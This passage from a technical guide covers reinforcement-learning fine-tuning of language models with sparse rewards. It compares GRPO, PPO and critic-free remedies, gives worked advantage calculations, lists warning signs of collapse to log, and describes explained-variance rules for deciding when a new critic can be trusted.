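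The same amplification can ruin a run when the weak signal doesn't track success at the task. Suppose four agents all fail a task but earn side rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Making the side rewards ten times smaller doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. A group with no successes, which would otherwise contribute nothing, therefore updates the policy as strongly as a group with real successes.

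*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied agents that earned a small bonus for predicting what they would see next. All eleven runs that kept the bonus with ordinary normalisation, which includes dividing by the standard deviation, collapsed. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Reducing the bonus tenfold did not help, but removing only the division restored success to the level of runs without the bonus. Developers who add a side reward to a sparse task therefore have more reason to drop the division than those who use only a reliable check of the final answer.

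### The early fall in entropy

Strong reinforcement of a few answers would matter less if the policy kept trying alternatives, but entropy usually falls fast. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Over 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. Accuracy and entropy moved together so closely that a simple curve fits them:

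R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is the accuracy on validation problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. At zero entropy, exp(H) = 1, so accuracy cannot exceed b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO, RLOO and a method with learned step rewards all followed the same curve.

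The fit doesn't establish that low entropy causes the plateau, because a model that is learning becomes both more accurate and more certain. When Cui and colleagues held entropy steady with an entropy bonus, accuracy was no better than with other methods, and when they did so with a KL penalty, accuracy got worse. Limiting updates only on the tiny share of tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy did help. It raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion. Where the policy keeps its variety seems to matter more than how much it has in total. Cui and colleagues also caution that other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models and data.

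Their theorem explains which updates lower entropy. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each choice, and for small steps, the change is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

Here η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of choice a, A(a) is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when training rewards choices that are already likely and rises when it rewards unlikely ones. If two options have probabilities of 99% and 1% and training favours the rarer one, entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69, when the two are equally likely, and then falls.

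Lone successes may not cause the early collapse, because reinforcing a truly rare choice at first increases variety. In a GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, so the easy prompts probably caused most of the fall in variety. Cui and colleagues also discarded uniform groups, so those groups could not have caused it.

The danger to hard prompts may be indirect. All prompts share the same weights, so certainty learned on easy problems can spread to hard ones before the policy has succeeded on them. This is an inference, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers some support, reporting that training also lowers the model's entropy on the text of prompts, fastest for prompts from the training domain but somewhat for others too. In runs where entropy collapsed more severely, the final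 model's confidence was also a poorer guide to its accuracy.

### The bias toward answers that are already likely

Average entropy does not show which correct answers a policy is losing. *Rewarding the Unlikely* studied this loss using proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The researchers used GRPO to train a model on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On held-out theorems, the trained model was clearly more likely than the original to find a proof within 16 attempts, but less likely to find one within several hundred.

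To find out why, they took the first 800 training problems and ranked each group's proofs by their probability before training. They checked which of the correct proofs were more likely after training. Training often raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the least likely ones.

The GRPO objective does not favour likely answers by itself. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a proof's probability further once it has grown by 20%, and a rare proof needs less added probability to reach that point than a common one. The paper therefore attributes the bias to the optimiser, but only by elimination. A formula from Cui and colleagues suggests another contributing cause. In their simplified policy, the score of a choice changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, because training samples likely choices more often. A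 common style of proof would then gain from more theorems than a rare one would.

*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) demonstrates such concentration in a small experiment. The policy started with equal probabilities over 50 options, which included three separate clusters of good ones. GRPO moved nearly all the probability to a single option. Because the objective included a KL penalty, its theoretical optimum covered all three clusters, so the concentration came from the path that training took.

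The remedy in *Rewarding the Unlikely* gives a correct proof a smaller reward if the policy already found it likely:

reward = R · (1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G)

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. The most likely answer in the group has rank 0. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct proofs, one the most likely answer and the other the least likely. Their advantages become about +1.42 and +2.00, instead of the +1.73 that each would get from R alone.

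Making several updates from the same batch also helped. Once the likely answers reach the clipping limit, further updates act mainly on the less likely ones. Over one pass through the 9,600 theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707 and ordinary GRPO proved 7,860. Two passes over each batch raised the total to 8,008, the modified reward raised it to 8,023, and the two together raised it to 8,065. These three versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong, but a control run with only the stronger penalty did little more than prevent the decline at high numbers of attempts. The second pass over each batch doubled the time per policy update from about 70 to 140 seconds, and training became unstable with four passes.

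This remedy has no effect, however, when only one answer in the group is correct. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in that answer's reward, so its advantage is still √(G − 1). The modified reward can protect a rare solution only when the group also contains a more common one.

### Answers that share an opening

Answers in a group often begin with the same words. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO therefore implicitly scores the intermediate steps of an answer, as a process reward model does. The contributions of answers that share an opening add up, so the opening is in effect scored by the average reward of those answers. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens in the group.

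When only one answer in a group of eight succeeds, credit is less indiscriminate because failures that share its opening offset some of the reinforcement that opening receives. If n answers share the opening, including the successful one, the total push on it is (8 − n)/√7. The push is +2.65 if no other answer shares the opening, +0.76 if five failures do, and zero if all eight answers begin the same way. Only the part unique to the success gets the full reinforcement, and that part can still contain mistakes and detours.

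The flaw that Sullivan and Koller identify appears when answers that share an opening earn less on average than the whole group. In their example, six answers earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three average 0.33, while the group averages 0.42, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22, which the update counts three times. Training therefore makes the start of the best answer less likely. With rewards of 0 and 1, this cannot happen to a group's only successful answer, because any set of answers that includes it averages at least as much as the group. It can happen when there are more successes, such as when a difficult method works in one of five attempts and an easier one works in all of the other three.

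It is debatable whether this is a defect. If the goal is to raise the average reward immediately, training should count an opening as often as the policy samples it and move away from one that currently does poorly. But this can hurt exploration, because the policy may abandon a method before learning to carry it out. The proposed alternative, λ-GRPO (unrelated to GRPO-λ), divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share the same text up to that point.

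The test used a small tree of four left-or-right choices. The best path earned 1, the other paths with the same opening earned a negative reward, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. In one setting, GRPO models found the best path early but had stopped producing it by the last 50 of 250 updates. During those 50 updates, λ-GRPO models took it 75% of the time. The task was designed to trigger the flaw, so the result shows that the flaw can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

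On five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the average score from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the differences were small, and some favored GRPO. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

None of these studies varied the number of successes per group while holding everything else constant. They show several ways a policy can lose variety, but the claim that rare successes make this worse is still an inference. Developers have to watch for loss of variety in their own runs.

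### Warning signs in multi-turn agents

The best-known warning signs come from agents that act over several turns. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three small tasks. In Bandit, the agent chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes and cannot undo a bad move. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid and sometimes slides in an unintended direction. Each batch used 16 rollouts for each of eight starting positions.

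Most runs on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and later collapsed, sooner with GRPO than with PPO. The researchers tracked the average reward, the spread of rewards within groups, the entropy, and the gradient norm, which measures the size of an update before the optimiser rescales it. The table gives the steps at which they saw the changes. Its two reward columns come from PPO runs.

| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
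|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

In Frozen Lake and Bandit, the spread of rewards changed about 50 steps before the average reward changed direction, but in Sokoban it gave no warning. The spread can also fall because every answer in some groups succeeds. In Frozen Lake, the agent was performing close to its best when the spread fell. Gradient spikes are easier to interpret, but they come late, and the runs rarely recovered after them.

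Both rising and falling entropy can be signs of trouble. Entropy declined steadily in a healthy GRPO run on Frozen Lake, but rose quickly or moved erratically in the GRPO runs that collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban. Reinforcing a rare success can also raise entropy for a while, so a sudden rise could reflect either collapse or renewed exploration. Reading a sample of the rollouts helps distinguish between them.

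The rollouts also became more repetitive. Early in training on the Bandit task, the agents reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might mean and which option would give the higher reward. Later they repeated the same phrases and went straight to the same conclusion. *RAGEN* calls this failure the Echo Trap and suggests that training had amplified shortcuts that earned rewards early on. One would expect this pattern if the agents had learned incidental features of a few successes, but the experiments do not trace the repeated phrases to particular early answers.

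A policy can also become repetitive while its entropy stays high. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) describes models whose reasoning varied between attempts but no longer depended on the problem, a failure it calls template collapse. Its test calculates the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning after each prompt in the batch, and counts how often the reasoning's own prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignored the problem would match its own prompt only about 1.6% of the time. A related measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.14 to −0.11 for entropy, which makes it a better predictor than entropy but still far from a reliable one.

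Their explanation links template collapse to sparse groups. They sorted prompts by how much the rewards varied and measured what drove the updates. When rewards varied less, the task contributed less to the updates, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus contributed about as much as before. So when most groups have uniform rewards, these two terms can steer the policy, even though neither depends on which answers are correct. At the start, only the entropy bonus has this effect, because the policy still equals the reference policy and so the KL penalty has no gradient.

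### What to log

No general threshold separates a healthy run from a failing one, and step numbers from small agents will not carry over to large models. The share of informative groups in the pilot is a starting point for comparison. Sampling many attempts at each of a fixed set of test prompts shows whether the policy is losing rare solutions. Runs with side rewards should log them separately. A warning rule that Wang derived from the analysis of prediction bonuses flagged three test collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. *What Broke & Why* recommends switching to Dr. GRPO if answers grow longer without becoming more accurate. Runs with a critic should also record its explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for.

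| What to log | Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All-wrong and all-correct groups, counted separately | All-wrong share stays above the pilot's estimate | The policy is not finding successes, or the format or checker is at fault |
| | All-correct share rises with the average reward | Normal progress, but the prompts are becoming too easy |
| Successes per informative group | Mostly one for many steps | Updates rest on a few answers, which someone should read |
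| Entropy | Falls steeply, then accuracy stalls | The policy has stopped trying alternatives |
| | Rises suddenly or swings | Possible instability, especially if the gradient norm also rises |
| Share of reasoning that matches its own prompt | Falls while entropy holds steady | Template collapse |
| Success in one attempt and in many attempts | The first rises and the second falls | The policy favours likely solutions and is losing rare ones |
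| Side rewards in all-wrong groups | They keep varying while task success falls | Normalisation may be amplifying the wrong signal |
| Response length | Grows while accuracy is flat | Division by length may be favouring long wrong answers |
| Gradient norm | Repeated spikes | Collapse is probably under way, so return to an earlier checkpoint |

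## Restoring the signal without adding a critic

Developers who find too many uniform groups can respond without adding a critic. They can choose which groups enter the update, change how much failures count, give the policy temporary help, or try to assign credit to smaller parts of each answer. None of these methods makes a prompt solvable by itself, and some add risks when successes are rare.

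### Discarding uniform groups and sampling more

The usual first step is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*. It discards every group whose responses all received the same reward and samples new prompts until groups with mixed rewards fill the batch.

The number of rollouts needed depends on the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1% and a group size of eight, 7.7% of groups are informative, so getting one informative group requires sampling about 13 groups, or 104 rollouts. Filling a batch with 128 informative groups takes about 13,255 rollouts, of which the software discards 12,231. At a pass rate of 25%, it would discard only about 114.

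Ordinary GRPO would waste just as many rollouts. It would spread the sampling over 13 updates with about ten informative groups each, whereas dynamic sampling combines it into one update with 128. Both methods find the same number of successes, but with dynamic sampling about 130 of them share an update instead of ten. A lucky answer therefore has less influence, but there are fewer updates.

With plain GRPO, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters reached 30% on AIME 2024. Four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. Yu and colleagues added the changes in a fixed order, so dynamic sampling might add more or less than eight points by itself. They found that dynamic sampling did not slow training much, because the run needed fewer steps and the longest answers largely determine how long generation takes. However, their main concern was prompts that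 the model always solves, which become more common as training goes on. A run that starts with mostly all-wrong groups may need far more resampling.

A more controlled comparison by He and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and three runs per method. GRPO scored 65.0% on MATH-500. Dropping uniform groups without replacing them gave 67.1%, and dynamic sampling gave 68.3% but used 1.8 times as many rollouts. The 1.2-point difference between dynamic sampling and dropping the groups is within the spread between runs, so dropping them may have been enough.

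Dynamic sampling also leaves very few of the hardest prompts in training, because a prompt with a pass rate of 50% is about 13 times as likely to enter the batch as one with a pass rate of 1%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) combines dynamic sampling with larger advantages for difficult prompts. If the policy solves none of the prompts, the batch never fills, so developers should cap the number of attempts.

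### Raising the upper clipping limit

DAPO's other change to exploration, Clip-Higher, lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. The usual clipping limit of 0.2 restricts a token that starts at 1%, but not one that starts at 90%, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit would let training push token probabilities towards zero.

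A token that starts at 1% probability can now reach 1.28% in one round of updates, instead of 1.2%. If every round reached the limit, going from 1% to 50% would take 16 rounds with the new limit, compared with 22 with the old one.

Clip-Higher adds no computation. In the same sequence of changes, it raised the AIME score from 36% to 38% and kept entropy from collapsing. Like all clipping, it has no effect when a run makes only one update per batch. Yu and colleagues warn that very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition.

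### Penalising all-wrong groups

AVSPO (adaptive virtual sample policy optimization), a method by He and colleagues, gives an all-wrong group a signal instead of discarding it. It adds invented rewards to the group before computing the mean and standard deviation. These rewards don't belong to any answers, so they affect the update only by changing the advantages of the real answers.

Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the method adds four virtual rewards of 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025. The mean of the twelve values is 0.021 and the standard deviation is 0.034. Each real answer therefore gets

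(0 − 0.021) / 0.034 ≈ −0.62

All eight answers become less likely, but the update gives no information about what to try instead. The penalty is also larger than the −0.38 that a wrong answer gets in a group with one success. As with side rewards, making the virtual rewards ten times smaller would not reduce it.

He et al. prove that, on average, this penalty moves the policy towards a higher pass rate. This average effect shrinks in proportion to the pass rate, but the update from any one group does not. In a simple policy with a separate score for each answer, the probability taken from a wrong answer goes to the other answers roughly in proportion to how likely they already are. At a pass rate of 1%, about 99% of that probability goes to other wrong answers.

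AVSPO needs no extra rollouts. Across six models, it raised average scores on seven benchmarks by about 4 to 6 points over GRPO. AVSPO also gives all-correct groups a positive advantage, and an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model separated the effect of this from the effect of treating all-wrong groups. Over five runs, GRPO averaged 58.6% on MATH-500, compared with 63.2% when AVSPO treated only the all-wrong groups and 67.2% when it treated both kinds.

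These gains warrant some caution. On GSM8K, five of the six models scored lower after AVSPO training than before any training, and all six did after GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 86.3% to 69.7% with AVSPO and 65.3% with GRPO. Either training made the models worse and AVSPO limited the decline, or the scores before and after training are not comparable. The training problems were also only moderately difficult, so the experiments provide little evidence about pass rates near 1%.

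Penalizing failures heavily can ruin a run when nearly every attempt fails. Prakash and Buvanesh tested a method that trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts, and that gives failures very large weights when the pass rate is low. With this method, the model's answers degenerated into repeated characters on a graph task that Dr. GRPO could learn. A stronger KL penalty at the start prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

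### Reducing the penalty for failures

*HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method, Hysteretic Policy Optimization, starts from Dr. GRPO's advantages and multiplies the negative ones by a weight α between 0 and 1. It also divides each answer's contribution by the average response length instead of that answer's own length.

The argument for HPO is that failures dominate the update when successes are rare. With a pass rate of 1% and groups of eight, the informative groups contain 6.7 failures for every success. This count is misleading because GRPO's advantages always sum to zero within a group. In Dr. GRPO, a lone success gets +0.875 and the seven failures get −0.125 each, for a total of −0.875. HPO therefore tilts the update towards imitating successes more than it corrects an imbalance in the advantages.

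That tilt can still be useful, because a failed answer may contain many good steps. Sana and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in 5G networks, after initial supervised training. The table shows the results for different weights.

| Weight on failures (α) | Final reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
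| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 696 |
| GRPO, for comparison | 0.73 | 729 |

Ignoring failures altogether led the model to make short guesses. Moderate weights worked best. The result for α = 1 suggests that the change in length normalisation did not produce the gain by itself.

An adaptive version, A-HPO, sets α to the number of positive advantages divided by the number of negative ones, but never below 0.4. It reached 0.84 without tuning of α. But it adapts little in a very sparse run. If all prompts have the same pass rate and groups contain eight answers, α stays at 0.4 until the pass rate reaches about 26%.

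The method's early advantage is less consistent on Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With four numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.54 with A-HPO and 0.40 with GRPO after 200 steps, but both reached 0.58 after 1,000 steps. On the weakest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, A-HPO scored slightly below GRPO after 200 steps (0.17 versus 0.19) and slightly above it after 1,000 (0.23 versus 0.20). This setting had the fewest successes, so HPO should have helped most here.

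AVSPO and HPO act on different groups, so a run could in principle use both. HPO softens the penalty in mixed groups but leaves all-wrong groups at zero. AVSPO penalises the all-wrong groups and doesn't change the mixed ones. The next table applies them to the earlier batch of 1,024 rollouts with ten successes. Because 92% of the groups in that batch are uniform, AVSPO adds eight virtual rewards to each of them instead of four, and the penalty grows to −0.81.

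| Method | Each success (10) | Failure beside a success (70) | Other failure (944) | Total weight of failures relative to successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| PPO, critic predicting 0.01 | +0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 | about 1 |
| A-HPO | +0.88 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |
| AVSPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.81 | about 30 |

With so few successes, failures would dominate AVSPO's update, so A-HPO is the safer choice. AVSPO makes more sense when all-wrong groups are a minority, as in its own tests, or when a pilot run shows that most failures share one avoidable fault.

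### Help that disappears during training

A policy that rarely succeeds alone may succeed with guidance in the prompt, but the finished model has to work without it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompt guidance in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* on open-ended tasks such as medical advice. Each question comes with a rubric that lists what a good answer should and should not contain. A second language model checks each item, and the points earned become the reward.

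RuscaRL also puts part of the rubric into the prompt. In a group of eight answers, the first is generated with the whole rubric, the last with none of it, and the others with amounts in between. The share of the rubric shown then falls along an S-shaped curve during training. With the best settings, nearly all the help disappears between 17% and 23% of the way through training, so the policy works without it for more than three quarters of the run.

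The policy writes each answer with the checklist in view, but the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer given the question alone, which matters for whether the skill lasts. Because answers written with more help tend to score higher, training partly teaches the model to imitate, without help, the answers it wrote with help.

The results suggest that the skill survives when the guidance is withdrawn. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters started at 23.4 on HealthBench-500, a set of 500 medical questions. It reached 52.0 when the rubric served only as a reward and 56.4 with RuscaRL. A method that kept the full rubric in the prompt throughout training reached 36.8. Zhou and colleagues attribute this lower score to dependence on the guidance. Withdrawing the guidance more slowly also worked less well than following the S-shaped curve. The best of 2,048 answers was better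 with RuscaRL than with rubric rewards alone, which suggests that the model had learned to write answers it could hardly produce before.

The benefit was smaller when the model had first been trained to imitate answers from GPT-4.1. RuscaRL then led by 1.4 points for the model above and trailed by 1.1 points for the corresponding base model. Imitation and scaffolding both help a model find good answers, so a run may need only one. RuscaRL also requires a rubric for every question and a model to grade the answers. Because partly good answers earn partial rewards, its tests do not show how well it would work with a reward of 0 or 1.

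### Varying how an answer begins

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, steer how the policy begins its response. They put a prefix before each problem and train only the prefix, not the language model. The prefix starts as ordinary text, such as an instruction to write down equations or to split the problem into cases. Training then adjusts the numbers that represent this text inside the model, so the prefix no longer corresponds to readable words.

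To keep two prefixes from becoming alike, the method (called IMAX) trains a small classifier to guess which prefix produced an answer. The reward is

R + 0.01 · log q

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct prefix. In an all-wrong group, the small factor gives no protection, just as shrinking Wang's prediction bonus gave none. Here, though, the damage is limited because the language model's own weights cannot change.

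With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, IMAX raised the chance of solving a MATH-500 problem in four attempts from 57.6% under ordinary prefix training to 69.2%, the same as full GRPO training. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 50.5%, compared with 59.8% for full training. The single-attempt gap was much larger with 8 billion parameters, where IMAX reached 41.0% and full training reached 65.3%. IMAX used between a sixth and a third of the computing time of full training.

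The prefixes have to stay in place when the model is used, so these experiments cannot show whether the skill survives without them. Xu and colleagues suggest using the prefixes to generate answers for later training of the policy, which would test this. Some of the benefit is available without training. Adding the two text instructions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's four-attempt score on AMC, another set of competition problems, from 54.1% to 67.4%, but did not raise its score on MATH-500. Trying a few instructions in the pilot is therefore an easy first experiment.

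### Partial solutions and easier problems

Another way to help the policy is to give it the first part of a correct solution and let it finish. Suppose a problem has a pass rate of 1% and its two halves are equally hard. Supplying the first half raises the pass rate to 10% and the share of informative groups of eight from 7.7% to 57%. But the policy gets no practice at writing the first half, so the supplied part has to shrink until the policy starts from the problem alone. Hints in the prompt work on the same principle, and He and colleagues mention Scaf-GRPO, which introduces them progressively.

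Training on easier problems avoids the need to withdraw anything from the prompt. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment, the model solved the hard ten-branch task only after they added five-branch graphs to the training set. A model trained only on the easier graphs still solved about 65% of the hard ones, compared with about 85% for a model trained on both.

Some easy problems don't help the model learn to solve harder ones. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases, the reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

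Developers would find it hard to predict such shortcuts for most tasks, but they may not have to. Prakash and Buvanesh found that an equal mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, and the model eventually solved every kind. Including a wide range of difficulty is therefore a sensible default, and the only extra compute goes to rollouts on easy problems. However, this evidence comes from a single artificial task and a small model. Mathematics and programming have no setting that makes a problem easier while keeping the skill it requires, so finding suitable easy problems will take more work there.

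### Finer credit from extra rollouts

The repairs described so far give every token of an answer the same advantage. *VinePPO* (2024) computes a separate advantage for each step, using sampled continuations instead of a critic to estimate values. The policy writes a few new continuations from each of several points in an answer, and the share that succeed serves as the value of that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. This is possible because a partial answer is only text, which the software can feed back to the policy at any point, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

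Sampling continuations from intermediate steps can provide a signal where GRPO has none. If an answer fails but some continuations from its third step succeed, the first three steps may get credit and a later step may get the blame. If an answer succeeds by luck, the continuations can show which step made the difference.

Estimating values this way requires generating much more text. For eight answers of ten steps each, sampling three continuations from each of the nine points between steps produces 216 continuations. If each is on average half as long as a full answer, they add as much text as 108 full answers, and training generates more than 14 times as much text as before. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) notes that this extra generation becomes harder to sustain as responses grow longer. The estimates are also rough. With three continuations, an estimate can only be 0, 1/3,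 2/3 or 1, and when the true chance of success is 50%, the typical error is 0.29.

When success is rare, the continuations that VinePPO samples usually all fail. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding, all three fail 97% of the time. VinePPO still failed on the hard graph task when Prakash and Buvanesh let it run about five times longer than Dr. GRPO and tried more continuations. Each training step also took about five times as long. VinePPO suits prompts that the policy already solves sometimes, but even on those, needing fewer updates does not necessarily mean it uses less compute.

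*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also describes a related approach, TreePO, which saves some computation by generating answers as a tree. It computes a shared opening once and compares the branches wherever they split.

### Traces without a critic

GRPO-λ tries to assign credit more finely without extra rollouts. Parthasarathi and colleagues start from GAE, which sums the changes in a critic's predictions, and rearrange the sum so that each change is credited to the tokens before it. The weights on those tokens, called traces, shrink by a factor of λ with each token further back. GRPO-λ has no critic, so it replaces each change with GRPO's advantage for the whole answer.

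The replacement removes most of what makes GAE useful. The advantage is the same at every token, so the traces cannot tell a good step from a bad one. They only weight tokens by position. In the first update after sampling, a token with n tokens from itself to the end of the answer gets the weight

(1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.99, the weight is 1 for the last token, 63 for a token 100 tokens from the end, and close to 100 for most tokens in a long answer.

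The method nevertheless beat GRPO. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and several training sets, scores rose by 1.2 to 5.8 points for four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with no noticeable increase in training time. Better credit assignment probably does not explain the gain. Parthasarathi and colleagues tested a simpler version whose weights grow towards the end of the answer, and it did about as well on average. If weighting the beginning and weighting the end both help, the benefit may come from something they share, such as larger updates relative to the KL penalty.

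Another possible source is a limit on negative advantages, which the researchers set to −0.1 to stop failures from destabilising training. In a group with one success in eight, this shrinks each failure's advantage from −0.38 to −0.1, much as HPO would with α at 0.26. Even with the limit, the policy moved further from the reference policy than with GRPO, and the researchers list less stable training as a drawback of the method.

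GRPO-λ has no effect on a group with no successes, because any weight multiplied by an advantage of zero is zero. To distinguish the steps of a single answer, a method needs an estimate of how the chance of success changes from step to step. VinePPO makes this estimate from new rollouts at every update, whereas a learned critic can reuse what it has learned from earlier rollouts if its predictions are good enough.

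## Deciding when a new critic can be trusted

At the start of a run, a new critic has been trained on few rollouts and, when successes are rare, on hardly any successful ones. It is therefore least accurate when it would be most useful as a supplement to group comparisons. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the critic's explained variance to test when its predictions have become good enough to use.

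### Explained variance

The formula for explained variance (EV), the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for, is

EV = 1 − Var(reward − prediction) / Var(reward)

Perfect predictions give a score of 1, and predicting the same number for every answer gives 0. The score has no lower limit, because predictions that vary widely without tracking the rewards add variation instead of removing it.

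Pan and colleagues split the variation into three parts to find out what the sign means. Let v be the true chance that an answer with a given beginning succeeds under the current policy.

- P_B, the state signal, is the variance of v across prefixes.
- P_A, the critic error, is the variance of the difference between the critic's prediction and v.
- R, the sampling noise, is the variation that remains because the same prefix can lead to success or failure. (In this section R does not stand for the reward.)

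The reward equals v plus noise, so its variance is P_B + R. Subtracting the prediction cancels v and leaves the noise minus the critic's error. If these two are unrelated, the variance of the difference is R + P_A. Therefore

EV = 1 − (R + P_A)/(P_B + R) = (P_B − P_A)/(P_B + R)

The denominator is always positive, so EV is positive exactly when the state signal exceeds the critic error. At λ = 1, the variance of the advantages is R + P_A with the critic as baseline and R + P_B with one average for all prefixes. A positive EV thus means that the critic gives less noisy advantages than the average does.

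Suppose 40% of answers succeed, with P_B = 0.04 and R = 0.20. The true chances of success then typically differ from 40% by 20 percentage points.

| Critic error P_A | Typical error | EV | Advantage variance with the critic | With one average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 30 points | −0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.04 | 20 points | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 10 points | +0.125 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0 | none | +0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

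Even a perfect critic scores only 0.17 here, because no prediction can remove the sampling noise. A low positive score therefore does not necessarily mean the critic is poor.

Sparse rewards make the test much harder to pass. At an average pass rate of 1%, the total variance is only 0.0099. If the true chances typically differ from 1% by two percentage points, P_B is 0.0004, and the critic must be accurate to within about two points to be useful at all. A critic with a typical error of ten points, which scored +0.125 above, would score −0.97 here.

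New critics often start with scores far below zero. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal, and one untrained critic started at −33.6, meaning its errors varied about 35 times as much as the rewards. Its score was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps. A critic trained beforehand stayed between 0.71 and 0.86, although that run also used different tasks and a more detailed reward.

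### Experiments with good and bad critics

Pan and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. For about the first 150 of 500 steps, EV stayed near or below zero, gradients were large, and the success rate was low and unstable. These results alone do not show that the critic caused the instability, since the policy was also at its weakest then.

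A second experiment tested the cause by damaging a good critic. The researchers trained an agent on Frozen Lake for 200 steps, then continued for 150 more while adding random noise to each of the critic's predictions. The predictions averaged about 0.5 in size, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. Performance fell further with each increase in noise and collapsed completely at 10.

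This is good evidence that a noisy critic harms the policy, but weaker evidence that the harm begins at an EV of zero, because the collapse happened very far below that. Ignoring small penalties for bad formatting, the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is at most 0.25, so noise of 0.3 lowers EV by at least 0.36 and noise of 10 lowers it by at least 400.

They also tried two ways of protecting the policy from a new critic. The first replaced the critic's predictions with the batch mean for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on Frozen Lake, while the critic kept training. The second trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the first policy update. Both made learning faster and steadier than an unmodified run with the same random seed.

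Two hundred steps of critic training use as many rollouts as the whole Frozen Lake run, while the batch mean needs no extra rollouts. Training the critic first also does not always help. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it on a small set of problems that their model could already solve.

### The switching rule and its guarantee

EVPO, short for explained variance policy optimization, repeats the choice of baseline throughout training. For each prompt, it

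1. samples a group of answers and records their rewards and the critic's predictions;
2. calculates EV for that group;
3. uses the critic's predictions as the baseline if EV is above zero, and the group's mean reward otherwise;
4. updates the policy and the critic, so the critic keeps learning even when the policy ignores it.

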